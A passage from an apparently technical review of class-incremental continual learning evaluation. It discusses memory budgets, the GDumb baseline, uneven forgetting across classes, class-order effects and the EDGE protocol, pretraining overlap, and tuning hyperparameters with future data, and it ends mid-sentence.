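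The number of images that take up as much memory as one network depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes of larger photographs, Zhou and colleagues used a bigger network, but the image size grew even more, so each network took up as much memory as only about 297 images. DER still led, with 67.14% against 62.12% for WA and 53.72% for plain replay. The calculation assumes uncompressed images, and compressing them would help replay by fitting more images in the same memory. The calculation also leaves out any temporary copy of the old network that a method needs for distillation during training.

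Because no single memory budget suits every device, Zhou and colleagues also plot accuracy against total memory and measure the area under the curve. iCaRL does better at the smallest budget, where DER has to use smaller networks, and DER does better at the largest. With ten tasks, DER has the larger area when the curve shows final accuracy (8.95 against 8.64), but iCaRL's area is slightly larger when it shows average incremental accuracy (10.81 against 10.74).

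### Training on the buffer alone

If a replay method scores well, the credit may belong to the stored images instead of anything the network retained. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania tested this with a deliberately simple method, GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner". It works in two steps:

1. As images arrive, it stores them until the memory is full. After that, an image enters only if its class has less than an equal share of the memory, and it replaces a random image from the largest class.
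2. When someone needs predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored images and nothing else.

GDumb's final network is trained only on the stored images, so it can't retain anything from earlier training. Yet it beat methods designed to prevent forgetting in single-pass experiments on CIFAR-10. With 200, 500 and 1,000 stored images, GDumb reached 35.0%, 45.8% and 61.3% accuracy, while ER reached 27.5%, 33.1% and 41.3%. ER-MIR, which replays the stored images whose loss the next update would increase most, reached 29.8%, 40.0% and 47.6%.

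GDumb scored 97.8% on Split MNIST with 4,400 images in memory, slightly above the 97.53% that Hsu and colleagues measured for joint training on all 60,000 images. This shows that the studies' training procedures also differed. GDumb makes many passes over its memory and, on datasets other than MNIST, blends pairs of training images to reduce overfitting. Some of its lead over ER may come from this more thorough training.

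GDumb was much less accurate than competing methods when they could make repeated passes over each task of a harder dataset. On CIFAR-100, split into twenty tasks of five classes, with 2,000 stored images, its final accuracy was 24.1%, compared with 42.9% for iCaRL and 46.9% for BiC, which corrects the outputs' bias towards new classes. In this setting, the other methods gained a lot from training on images they later discarded.

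The paper also reports a reversal on CIFAR-100 when the first task has 50 classes and each later task has one. In that setting, GDumb's average incremental accuracy was 58.4%, against 44.2% for iCaRL and 47.1% for BiC. The paper suggests that the longer sequence of tasks hurt the other methods, but that can't explain GDumb's own score. Both experiments end with 20 images per class, so a network trained only on those images should do about equally well in each. The paper describes the second experiment as starting from a network trained on the first 50 classes. If GDumb used that network, its features didn't come from the buffer alone, and the reversal isn't a fair test of the idea.

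According to Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, GDumb's claim is that methods needn't minimise forgetting of earlier images, since training on the latest memory recovers their performance. The CIFAR-10 results support this, but the twenty-task CIFAR-100 results don't. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) questions whether GDumb counts as a continual learner at all, because it carries no knowledge from one task to the next and reduces the problem to choosing which images to keep. This is a fair objection to using GDumb as a solution, but the same properties make it a useful baseline, because a replay method that can't beat GDumb has gained nothing from the data it didn't store.

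GDumb can get a high forgetting score without overwriting anything, like the random guesser described by Michel and colleagues. On the twenty-task split, its accuracy averaged 45.2% over all stages but was 24.1% at the end, partly because it had to store fewer examples of each old class to make room for new ones.

GDumb depends entirely on its memory, so it is well suited to testing ways of filling that memory. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) kept the total space fixed and shrank the images so that more would fit. This raised the best final accuracy of replay systems by 6% to 67%, depending on the experiment. A limit on the number of images can therefore favour different methods than a limit on bytes.

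### Equal numbers of images, unequal forgetting

*Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* measures how much forgetting differs between classes, over 1,200 training stages on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with many different class orders. Each experiment kept 8%, 20% or 40% of the images in every class for rehearsal. On CIFAR-100, that is 40, 100 or 200 images per class, at least twice the usual 20.

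The study measures forgetting relative to each class's initial accuracy. On average, after the second task on CIFAR-100, the most-forgotten class had lost 59 percentage points more of its initial accuracy than the least-forgotten class. If both had started at 80%, one could have ended at 72% and the other at 25%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the difference was 70 points. In 12% of the stages, at least one old class improved slightly.

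These figures compare the two most extreme classes, so they tend to grow with the number of classes, even if forgetting is no more uneven. Comparing the more-forgotten half of the classes with the less-forgotten half is more robust, and that gap was still 25 points on CIFAR-100 and 28 on Tiny-ImageNet. Some of the gap must be noise, since CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class and sorting classes by their results always produces a gap. But the pattern was consistent across class orders, task sizes and memory sizes.

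A medical system with moderate average forgetting may therefore have lost most of its ability to recognise a particular disease.

The study also examines why some classes are forgotten more than others. The best predictor was how strongly a class is affected by the mismatch between the training updates its stored images produce and those its full data would have produced. On CIFAR-100, ranking classes by this measure closely matched ranking them by forgetting, with a correlation of about 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. On Tiny-ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.68. These correlations don't prove that the mismatch causes the forgetting. A learner with limited memory also couldn't calculate the measure, because doing so requires the full old data.

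### Is a ban on stored images justified?

Masana and colleagues give two main reasons to limit stored data. Some devices, such as robots, can't store all the data they collect. The law may also prevent an organisation from keeping data. For example, health legislation can rule out storing patients' data long term.

Limited storage is a weak reason to restrict access to old data on the usual benchmarks. A memory of 2,000 CIFAR images takes about 6 MB, and the whole CIFAR-100 training set takes 154 MB. L2P, a method in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues that stores no old images, uses a pretrained network with 85.7 million weights, which takes about 343 MB. The space this network takes up could hold every training image twice. Storage could still be a constraint for a robot that records video all day, but a test on CIFAR-100 doesn't reproduce that situation.

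Computation can limit a learner more than storage does. Zhou and colleagues point out that when data arrives quickly, there may be too many old examples to revisit during training. The useful restriction would then be on computation, with no limit on storage.

Privacy is a much better reason than storage cost to ban keeping old data, because a hospital may have to delete its patients' scans however cheap storage is. But banning only the images may not be enough. Generative models are built to produce images like those they learned from, and stored features can also contain personal details. A privacy rule therefore needs to cover everything derived from the data, including some of the substitutes that exemplar-free methods rely on.

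A ban on storing old data also changes which method looks best. In the ten-task CIFAR-100 experiments by Zhou and colleagues, LwF had a final accuracy of 23.25% and EWC 12.44%, both without stored images, while plain replay with 2,000 stored images (6 MB) reached 41.01%. LwF's lead over EWC is relevant to an organisation that must delete its data, but both methods are poor choices for one that is allowed to keep that many images.

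## How much does the order of classes matter?

The order in which classes arrive can change a method's final accuracy by more than 25 points or by less than one. Methods that train a whole network from scratch tend to vary most, and some methods built on pretrained networks hardly vary at all. An average over three random orders is noisy, though it usually separates methods that differ by a lot. It gives very little information about a method's accuracy under the worst possible order.

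### All 90 sequences of six classes

Most benchmarks have far too many orders to test them all. Lai and colleagues therefore took the first six classes of CIFAR-100 and divided them into three tasks of two. Six classes have 6! = 720 orderings, but swapping the two classes within a task changes nothing, so the number of different sequences is

$$\frac{6!}{(2!)^3}=90$$

They ran each method on all 90 orders and compared the results with two procedures that test only three orders each. The common procedure picks all three at random, here with the seeds 0, 42 and 1993. Their own protocol, EDGE, uses one order chosen to be easy, one chosen to be hard and one random. The table gives the lowest and highest final average accuracy in percent. The last four methods start from a pretrained network.

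| Method | All 90 sequences | Three seeds | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.50–39.00 | 26.17–27.50 | 12.50–28.17 |
| DER | 16.83–45.50 | 24.17–34.17 | 26.35–41.33 |
| iCaRL | 36.33–53.33 | 43.00–43.00 | 38.50–43.33 |
| MEMO | 21.83–56.67 | 36.50–51.17 | 35.67–56.67 |
| L2P | 71.83–92.50 | 83.83–87.33 | 72.83–92.00 |
| MOS | 92.17–97.67 | 95.33–95.83 | 93.83–96.67 |
| EASE | 95.33–95.83 | 95.50–95.50 | 95.33–95.67 |
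| RanPAC | 98.50–98.83 | 98.67–98.83 | 98.67–98.83 |

EWC's accuracy is 26.5 points higher with its best class order than with its worst. RanPAC's accuracy varies by only a third of a point, or two of the 600 test images. RanPAC builds its classifier from class statistics on top of pretrained features, so the order has little effect. Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee stable accuracy across orders, since L2P also starts from a pretrained network and varies by almost 21 points.

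Across the three seeds, EWC's lowest accuracy is higher than DER's, 26.17% against 24.17%, although EWC's true minimum is lower. Lai and colleagues treat this as an unfair comparison of the methods. But papers that test three orders normally compare averages, and DER's average over the same three seeds is higher than EWC's.

Each sequence has one recorded accuracy, so the ranges include ordinary variation between training runs as well as the effect of order. They also compare only the best and worst results. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, these extremes lie about five standard deviations apart for 90 draws, so EWC's 26.5-point range would correspond to a standard deviation of a little over 5 points.

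Six methods trained from scratch had worst accuracies between 10.06% and 12.85% on six classes from ImageNet-R, a dataset of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Lai and colleagues conclude that hard sequences limit all designs about equally. But random guessing would score 16.7% on six classes, so the methods' scores may be similar only because they could hardly go lower.

### How good is an average over three orders?

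The usual measure of how far a sample average may be from the true average is its standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of draws. If accuracy varies across orders with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error for three orders is

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{3}}\approx 2.3\text{ points}$$

The standard deviation also has to be estimated from the same three results. If the estimate is 4 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either side of the average. With ten orders and the same estimate, it extends about 3 points either side.

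A standard deviation of 4 points is fairly high for the usual benchmark. Masana and colleagues ran each method with the same ten seeds on CIFAR-100. With ten equal tasks and 2,000 stored images, the standard deviation was 2.1 points for fine-tuning with replay, 1.7 for iCaRL and 3.5 for LUCIR. Joint training varied by 2.2 points, so much of this spread may have little to do with forgetting. With a first task of 50 classes, the standard deviation rose to 4.7 points for iCaRL and reached 8.5 for RWalk, which, like EWC, penalises changes to important weights. In some runs the weight-penalty methods barely learned the later tasks.

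Using the same orders for every method makes comparisons more precise, because an order that is hard for both methods lowers both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. For methods A and B with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, tested on the same $n$ orders, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores across orders. With standard deviations of 4 points and three orders, it is 3.3 points if the scores are unrelated and 1.5 points if the correlation is 0.8. The gain disappears if the two methods find different orders hard.

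The average accuracy over three random class orders is an unbiased estimate, although Lai and colleagues argue that it tends to be too high. Any particular three orders may give an average that is too high or too low, but the errors average out to zero over repeated draws. If accuracy has a long lower tail, with a few orders doing much worse than the rest, overestimates could still be more common than underestimates, but the underestimates would be larger. The paper's data suggest such a tail. It describes accuracy as close to normally distributed, but it tested this on accuracies that had been transformed to look normal. In 12 of 18 cases, the chosen transformation was of the kind that corrects for a long lower tail.

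The complaint that three class orders understate the variance is partly right, because the paper divides the sum of squared deviations by three. With three draws, this makes the estimate a third too low on average. Dividing by two removes the bias.

A better objection to the three seeds is that everyone uses them. According to Masana and colleagues, the seed 1993 comes from the original iCaRL code, which set it just before shuffling the classes. If every paper tests the same orders, any peculiarity of those orders affects every paper in the same way, and reading more papers doesn't average it out.

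### Do 100 classes need 20,000 orders?

For $N$ classes in $K$ tasks of $M$ classes each, the number of sequences is $|\Omega|=N!/(M!)^K$. With 100 classes in ten tasks, that is about $10^{92}$. Lai and colleagues ask how many random sequences $L$ would guarantee, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that their average accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the average over all sequences. Their Theorem 1 gives the condition

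$$L\left(1-\frac{L-1}{|\Omega|-1}\right)\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\Omega|}{\delta}$$

For a tolerance of 10 percentage points ($\varepsilon=0.1$) and 95% confidence, they put $L$ at about 20,000 and call random sampling "fundamentally impractical". That estimate relies on an approximation that ignores the division by $(M!)^K$. With the exact count of sequences, $L$ is about 10,800.

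Neither number is necessary, because the size of $|\Omega|$ shouldn't matter. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for the average of random draws between 0 and 1, requires only

$$L\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\ln 40}{0.02}\approx 185$$

Similarly, the precision of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. The extra $|\Omega|$ comes from a union bound, which the proof uses to guarantee many estimates at once, but here there is only one average to estimate.

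Theorem 1 is still true, since 10,800 sequences are more than enough, but it doesn't show that so many are necessary. The six-class experiment has 90 possible sequences. With the same tolerance, the left side of the theorem's condition never exceeds 23, while the right side is about 409. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for any number of sequences, even though running all 90 gives the exact average.

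Even 185 orders is a pessimistic estimate, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for accuracies anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the standard deviation is 4 points and accuracies are roughly normal, a single random order falls within 10 points of the average more than 95% of the time. Getting within 2 points with 95% confidence requires averaging about 16 orders, and getting within 1 point requires about 62. In the paper's six-class experiments, five or six random sequences described the distribution as well as EDGE's three, and the two procedures converged after ten to twenty sequences.

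Random sampling is much worse at finding extremes, which is the strongest reason to choose some sequences deliberately. Three different sequences drawn at random from 90 have a 1 in 30 chance of including the worst one. On a large benchmark, three random orders have a 14% chance of including one from the worst 5%, and it takes 59 orders to raise that chance to 95%.

### Choosing easy and hard sequences

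EDGE chooses sequences by the similarity between neighbouring tasks. If $C_i$ is the set of classes in task $i$ and $\mathrm{Sim}(c,c')$ is the similarity of two classes, the score of a sequence $O$ is

$$S(O)=\frac{K}{(K-1)N}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\;\sum_{c\in C_i}\;\sum_{c'\in C_{i+1}}\mathrm{Sim}(c,c')$$

Suppose the six classes are apple, pear, bus, lorry, cat and dog. Let the similarity be 0.9 for apple and pear, for bus and lorry, and for cat and dog, and 0.2 for every other pair. If each similar pair forms one task, all eight comparisons between classes in neighbouring tasks are 0.2, and the score is 0.4. If the tasks are instead apple and bus, then pear and lorry, then cat and dog, two comparisons are 0.9 and six are 0.2, and the score is 0.75. EDGE treats the first sequence as hard and the second as easy.

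The protocol works as follows:

1. It encodes the class names with CLIP's text encoder and computes the similarity of every pair.
2. For the hard sequence, it clusters similar classes and keeps them in the same task as far as the task size allows.
3. It starts with the task least similar to the rest and keeps adding the remaining task with the lowest similarity to those already placed.
4. It repeats this for coarser and finer clusters and keeps the sequence with the lowest score.
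5. For the easy sequence, it spreads similar classes across tasks and maximises the score instead.
6. It adds one random sequence and reports the mean and standard deviation of the three results.

The method takes about half a second to build a sequence of ten tasks from 100 classes. It relies on class names, which can be a poor guide to appearance. For seven kinds of skin lesion, similarities between names correlated at only 0.28 with similarities between images. The correlation rose to 0.65 when a language model expanded each name into a short visual description.

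In many cases, EDGE finds class sequences that give close to the lowest and highest possible accuracy. On CUB, a set of 200 bird species, L2P reached 58.5% accuracy on EDGE's hard sequence and 72.3% on its easy one. Of 600 random sequences, only six scored below 58.5% and none scored above 72.3%. EDGE is less reliable on the six-class CIFAR-100 test. Its lowest result for DER was 26.35%, while three random seeds gave 24.17%, which is closer to the true minimum of 16.83%. Its highest result for EWC was almost 11 points below the true maximum.

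In the paper's main benchmark, with different settings from the 600-sequence test, the two protocols gave these accuracies on the bird species:

| Method | Range, three random orders | Range, EDGE | Average, three random orders | Average, EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 66.18–68.56 | 59.75–76.00 | 67.25 | 67.31 |
| CODA-Prompt | 70.32–71.56 | 67.83–76.42 | 70.74 | 71.94 |
| Hide-Prompt | 81.69–82.77 | 80.49–85.44 | 82.06 | 82.90 |
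| EASE | 81.09–83.06 | 81.56–83.33 | 82.21 | 82.45 |
| MOS | 88.87–89.39 | 87.69–90.16 | 89.08 | 89.08 |
| RanPAC | 89.34–89.75 | 89.31–89.90 | 89.49 | 89.66 |

L2P's range grows from about 2 points to 16, but its average barely changes. Across all six comparisons in the benchmark (three datasets, each with pretrained and untrained networks), the two averages for a method differ by at most 1.8 points. The ranking by average is the same in four of the six comparisons. In the other two, one pair of methods less than half a point apart swaps order.

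Rankings can change more when methods are compared by their worst or best case. RanPAC and MOS have similar averages on the bird species, but MOS has the higher best case and RanPAC has the higher worst case, so someone who can't control the order might reasonably choose RanPAC.

EDGE's average and standard deviation are harder to interpret than its range. An average that deliberately includes two extremes is unbiased only if the midpoint between them equals the true average. For example, if a method averages 84% over all sequences, with extremes of 70% and 90%, EDGE's average would be about 81.3%. Theorem 2 is meant to show that adding extreme sequences reduces the number of random ones needed, but its proof assumes this bias is zero.

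The theorem's numerical example doesn't work either. In it, all accuracies are assumed to lie within a 10-point range, so the accuracy from any single sequence is already within 10 points of the average. According to the paper, however, an estimate that close takes about 50 random sequences.

EDGE's standard deviation overstates how much results vary across typical orders. In the 600-sequence test, results from random orders spanned less than 15 points, which suggests a standard deviation of at most about 2.4 points if they were roughly normally distributed. Two of EDGE's three results are 58.5% and 72.3%, so its standard deviation is at least 5.6 points, whatever the third result is.

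### Should neighbouring tasks be similar?

Lai and colleagues argue that moving between dissimilar tasks forces larger changes in the weights and so causes more forgetting. For most methods they tested, accuracy across the 90 sequences rose with the similarity score. Other experiments suggest the opposite.

Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, kept the tasks fixed and changed only their order. In their first tasks, a network sorted artificial images of striped patterns into two categories. Swapping the last two of three tasks changed average forgetting by 11 points and average accuracy by 6. In another test with six tasks, changing the order affected forgetting significantly more than retraining with a new random seed did.

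They then treated each order as a path through the tasks and expected the shortest path, with the most similar neighbours, to cause the least forgetting. The longest path did better, with 5.6 points less forgetting than the shortest. For real images, where the true distances between tasks are unknown, they used

$$c(j,k)=g_k^{\top}H_j\,g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the new task's loss and $H_j$ describes the curvature of the old task's loss. The result measures how sharply the old loss curves in the direction of the first training step on the new task. The table shows how much choosing the path with the highest total reduces forgetting.

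| Tasks | Compared with the lowest-total path | Compared with a random path |
|---|---|---|
| Striped patterns | 6.5 points | 2.1 points (not significant) |
| MNIST, five pairs of digits | 9.8 points | 5.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, five pairs of classes | 10.5 points | 4.3 points (not significant) |
| CIFAR-100, ten pairs of classes | 3.5 points | 2.6 points (not significant) |

The paper's text gives 1.1 points for the CIFAR-10 comparison, but 10.5 fits its other results. The effect was smaller with ten tasks than with five. Choosing a good order clearly beat choosing a bad one, but it was significantly better than a random order only on MNIST. All tasks shared a single yes-or-no output, so these experiments are domain-incremental rather than class-incremental.

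Li and Hiratani (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a linear model in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*. They recommend ordering tasks from unusual to typical and placing dissimilar tasks next to each other. Both rules held in tests on task-incremental image classification.

The proof behind EDGE, Theorem 3, also starts from a linear model, using a formula that Sen Lin and three co-authors published in 2023. The relevant part of the error after $T$ tasks is

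$$\frac{1-r}{T}\left(D_T+r\,D_{T-1}+r^2D_{T-2}+\dots+r^{T-1}D_1\right)$$

where $r$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $D_i$ adds up the squared distances between the ideal weights for task $i$ and those for each of the other tasks. This term compares each task with all the others and gives later tasks more weight. It is smallest when the tasks most like the rest come last, which matches Li and Hiratani's first rule, and it attaches no special importance to neighbours. Partway through the proof, Lai and colleagues replace $r^{T-i}$, the weight of task $i$, with a factor that depends on how far apart two tasks are in the sequence, and then keep only neighbouring tasks. They give no justification for either step, so the theorem is weak support for the similarity score.

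The score may still predict accuracy for another reason, since EDGE changes which classes share a task as well as the order of the tasks. Its hard sequences put similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task, so the network has to make fine distinctions within each task and may learn narrower features. The 90 sequences consist of 15 groupings in six orders each, so comparing the existing runs could separate the effects of grouping and order.

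Masana and colleagues also found that grouping similar classes into tasks can significantly lower accuracy compared with random orders. They built the tasks from CIFAR-100's 20 broader categories, such as fish and flowers. They ordered the groups from easy to hard or from hard to easy, judging difficulty by the accuracy of a jointly trained network. Without stored images, LwF's accuracy varied considerably between the orderings. Storing 20 images per class reduced the variation, so they conclude that random orders are often enough for testing methods that store images.

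This result does not fit well with the theory of task confusion. If the main problem is that a network never compares classes from different tasks, putting apples and pears in different tasks should hurt performance, because comparison matters most for similar classes. The difference in results between related and random tasks suggests that the quality of the features learned in each task also matters.

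In another experiment, Masana and colleagues cycled through flowers, birds, human actions and aircraft four times, with ten new classes in each of the 16 tasks. LwF and another distillation method, EEIL, both with stored images, forgot more of an early task when the new task came from the same domain, and their accuracy on it recovered slightly during less similar tasks. This class-incremental result agrees with Bell and Lawrence's finding on forgetting. Part of the drop probably comes from the added difficulty of telling old birds from new birds.

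### Searching for the hardest tasks

EDGE fixes its sequences before training starts. *CLDyB* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses each task based on how the methods performed on the previous ones. It draws tasks from a pool of about 2.5 million images, covering 2,403 classes from 26 datasets, and evaluates nine methods for pretrained networks.

To choose the next task, they:

1. Draw one class at random, then repeatedly add the class whose average features are most similar to those already chosen, according to the current networks.
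2. Repeat this to build many candidate tasks, cluster them by which networks find them difficult, and sample from the different clusters.
3. Use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations, to look one task ahead.
4. Train every method on the task with the highest estimated difficulty, then start again.

The difficulty score is average forgetting $F_T$ minus learning accuracy $L_T$. With forgetting measured from each task's initial accuracy, the formula that links these quantities to final average accuracy $A_T$ gives

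$$F_T-L_T=-A_T+\frac{F_T}{T}$$

On a long sequence the last term is small, so the search mostly selects for low final accuracy. It favours orders that, like EDGE's hard sequences, group similar classes into the same task.

Chen and colleagues run the search on all the methods together to produce a standard set of difficult sequences, and on each method separately to find its particular weaknesses. Separate searches are useful for testing one method's robustness, but their scores can't be used to rank the methods because each method is tested on different sequences. The shared sequences are hard for the methods included in the search, so a newer method may score better on them partly because the search didn't target its weaknesses.

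Lai and colleagues raise the same concern about two simpler searches of their own, which often found sequences that were hard for only one method. They report that EDGE's sequences were hard for a wider range of methods.

### All 24 orders of four driving tasks

In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested four algorithms on all 24 orders of four tasks, rather than on a sample of orders. They trained a network to predict where a road user will end up, with a different kind of road for each task. They ran each combination of algorithm and order three times, and the 288 runs were enough to separate the effect of order from ordinary training variation. The study isn't class-incremental, because the network has one prediction head and no classes to choose between.

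The table groups the results by starting task. Each error is the distance in metres between the true endpoint and the closest of the network's predictions. Negative backward transfer means predictions on old tasks improved after later training.

| Starting task | Training examples | Error after the first task | Average error on each task when new | Backward transfer | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
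| Urban merging | 5,378 | 21.52 | 6.25 | −12.23 | 1.28 |
| Highway merging | 50,905 | 2.77 | 1.81 | −0.12 | 1.52 |
| Intersections | 134,269 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.50 |
| Roundabouts | 103,540 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 1.48 |

Task order explained 65% to 91% of the variation in current-task error and backward transfer, while the choice of algorithm explained 1% to 3%. At least 90% of the order effect came from which task was first. The urban merging task is 10 to 25 times smaller than the others, and networks that started with it learned it very badly. When current-task error excluded the first stage, order explained about a quarter of its variation and differences between repeat runs explained about half.

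A bad start also makes backward transfer look excellent. This study averages backward transfer over every stage, so the initial error on the first task counts at all three later stages, with a total weight of

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}\right)=\frac{11}{18}$$

The improvement of 12.23 metres mostly reflects recovery from a high initial error of 21.52 metres, although these runs also had the lowest final error.

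Swapping the last two tasks after urban merging and highway merging reversed the ranking of all four algorithms by current-task error. But the gap between first and second place was within ordinary training variation in both cases, and most of the difference arose during the first task, which the two orders share. Someone who ran each order only once could easily have attributed the reversal to task order.

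The ranking by final error was much more stable. SyReM, a replay method that also limits increases in the loss on stored examples, averaged 1.08 metres, against 1.43 for the next-best algorithm and 1.63 for plain fine-tuning. Its lead exceeded the training variation in 17 of the 24 orders, and no other algorithm led by that much in any order. GSM, another replay method, ranked first on backward transfer in metres, but only 0.03 metres ahead of fine-tuning. SyReM ranked first on that measure too when the six orders that begin with urban merging were excluded.

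## Can methods be compared when pretraining, tuning and compute differ?

A comparison of methods is fair only if they all start from the same network, are tuned in the same way and use about the same amount of computation. The term "class-incremental" specifies none of this. In class-incremental experiments, pretraining and tuning change both scores and rankings. Limits on computation do too, but the clearest reversals in ranking come from data streams that aren't class-incremental.

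### When a new class isn't new

Suppose lions appear in the second task of Split CIFAR-100 and tigers in the seventh. A network that starts with random weights has to learn both classes without ever training on them together. A network pretrained on ImageNet-1K has already trained on labelled photographs of both together, so its features can separate lions from tigers before the first task begins. Pretraining therefore provides some of the joint training that the split prevents.

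All 200 classes in Split ImageNet-R are also ImageNet classes, so only the style of the images is new to a network pretrained on ImageNet.

To limit overlap between pretraining and test classes, *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) removed 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes because they matched or resembled classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. It pretrained a network on the other 611 and compared methods with and without this pretraining. With pretraining, the replay method DER++ improved from 46.88% to 66.89%, and PASS, which stores no images, improved from 32.42% to 68.25%. DER++ therefore went from leading by 14 points to trailing by 1. The final difference is too small to establish a winner, but pretraining clearly changed the comparison. Since the pretraining data excluded similar classes, most of the gain probably came from generally useful features.

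That experiment doesn't show how much the 389 overlapping classes would have added. To measure this, researchers could pretrain the same network twice, once with the overlapping classes and once with the same number of images from unrelated classes.

Other evidence is less direct. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that near-identical copies of test images in the pretraining data raise measured accuracy, but it tests only ordinary classification. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* repeats its prompt initialisation without the 389 classes and concludes that leaked information didn't cause its improvements.

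In the extreme case, the network learns nothing from the stream. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) tested an unmodified CLIP network and found that it beat the leading continual learning methods of the time. The paper acknowledges that CLIP's pretraining data may have included some of the test classes. Because CLIP's weights never changed, the result measures the quality of its pretraining and provides little evidence about preventing forgetting.

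### Class averages against learned prompts

Janson and colleagues proposed a simple way to check how much of a method's accuracy comes from pretraining. In *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (Janson, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), they froze a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They then labelled each test image by the nearest class average, as iCaRL does, except that they never trained the features and averaged all the training images of a class:

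$$\mu_k=\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{x\in C_k}\phi(x),\qquad \hat{y}=\arg\min_k\|\phi(x)-\mu_k\|$$

where $C_k$ is the set of training images of class $k$ and $\phi(x)$ are the features of image $x$. Pelosin (2022), in *Simpler is Better*, had proposed a similar baseline a few months earlier. It changes no weights and needs only kilobytes of memory for the class averages.

The table compares class averages with L2P, which learns prompts for the same frozen network. Joint training has all the data, while the other methods store no old images. The scores are final average accuracies in percent.

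| Benchmark | EWC | Class averages | L2P | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100, ten tasks | 47.01 | 83.70 | 83.83 | 90.85 |
| Five datasets, one per task | 50.93 | 79.84 | 81.14 | 93.93 |
| Split ImageNet-R, ten tasks | 35.00 | 55.56 | 61.57 | 79.13 |

On Split CIFAR-100, learning prompts had almost no benefit over averaging the pretrained model's original features. L2P's 83.83% on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its ability to learn from the stream, although the score looks impressive beside results from networks trained from scratch. On Split ImageNet-R, learning prompts improved accuracy by 6 points.

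Good features alone don't ensure high accuracy or low forgetting. When Janson and colleagues trained an ordinary output layer on the same frozen features, one task at a time, it scored 17.72% on Split CIFAR-100, with 59.09 points of forgetting. Classifying with class averages scored 66 points higher, and that difference comes entirely from the classifier. They report no forgetting score for class averages. The averages never change once computed, but the usual forgetting formula could still give a score above zero.

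More recent results also depend on the dataset. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) compared class averages with DSDM, a more elaborate method, using the same smaller network pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Class averages were slightly better on CIFAR-10, worse on CIFAR-100 and much better on CORe50, a set of objects filmed in different surroundings. In the 2026 tests of TAP described earlier, plain averages of CLIP features scored 7.5 points lower than TAP on CIFAR-100.

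Refined versions of the averaging approach often do better than prompts. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) describes several, including ones that account for how features vary within a class and ones that, like RanPAC, project the features into a larger space. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) compared two such methods with three prompt methods. On 200 bird species split into ten tasks, the prompt methods scored between 69.75% and 72.30%. Adam-Adapter, which adapts the network on the first task and then uses class averages, scored 85.90%, and RanPAC scored 89.99%. On ImageNet-R, the prompt methods scored between 66.33% and 72.86%, Adam-Adapter scored 72.68%, and RanPAC scored 79.59%. Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that RanPAC beat L2P and CODA-Prompt on bird species.

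A stronger pretrained network can matter more than the training method. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, trained networks to recognise landmarks in photographs that arrived in order of upload. When both methods started from the same pretrained network, training all the weights finished ahead of training only the output layer, by 23.73 points with ImageNet pretraining and by 9.45 points with stronger pretraining that added a billion Instagram images. But training only the output layer of the stronger network beat training all the weights of the weaker one by an average of 8.08 points. Comparing the two methods on different networks could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

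### How tuning uses data from the future

Researchers have to choose several settings before training, such as the learning rate and the strength of EWC's penalty. These settings are called hyperparameters. The usual way to choose them is:

1. Train the network on the whole sequence of tasks with one combination of settings.
2. Measure its accuracy on all the tasks at the end.
3. Repeat this with other combinations and pick the best.
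4. Train again with the chosen settings and report the result.

On a ten-task benchmark, accuracy on tasks 3 to 10 helps determine the penalty that EWC uses during task 2. A learner in real use couldn't set the penalty this way, because the later data wouldn't exist yet. Van de Ven and Tolias point out that tuning this way breaks the rule that a learner visits each task once and in sequence. They argue that using separate validation images from each task doesn't solve the problem, because some of those images still come from future tasks.

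Some studies also tune on the test images, so they may select settings that happen to suit those images. Cha and Cho list papers that did this, including the original papers on BiC, WA, DER and FOSTER. Van de Ven and Tolias did too, to give the methods competing with generative replay their best chance. They then did 20 new training runs with the selected settings, which reduces the effect of a lucky run, but they still tested on the images they had used for tuning.

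### Why EWC needed an unusually strong penalty

The range of settings tried during tuning can greatly affect a method's reported accuracy. On task-incremental Split MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias measured 98.64% for EWC and 87.19% for fine-tuning, whereas several earlier reports had found EWC uncompetitive. Van de Ven and Tolias got a different result because they tried a much wider range of penalty strengths and selected values several orders of magnitude above the usual ones.

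The explanation lies in how EWC estimates importance. At the end of a task, it averages the squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's predicted class. For an output weight of that class, the squared gradient is

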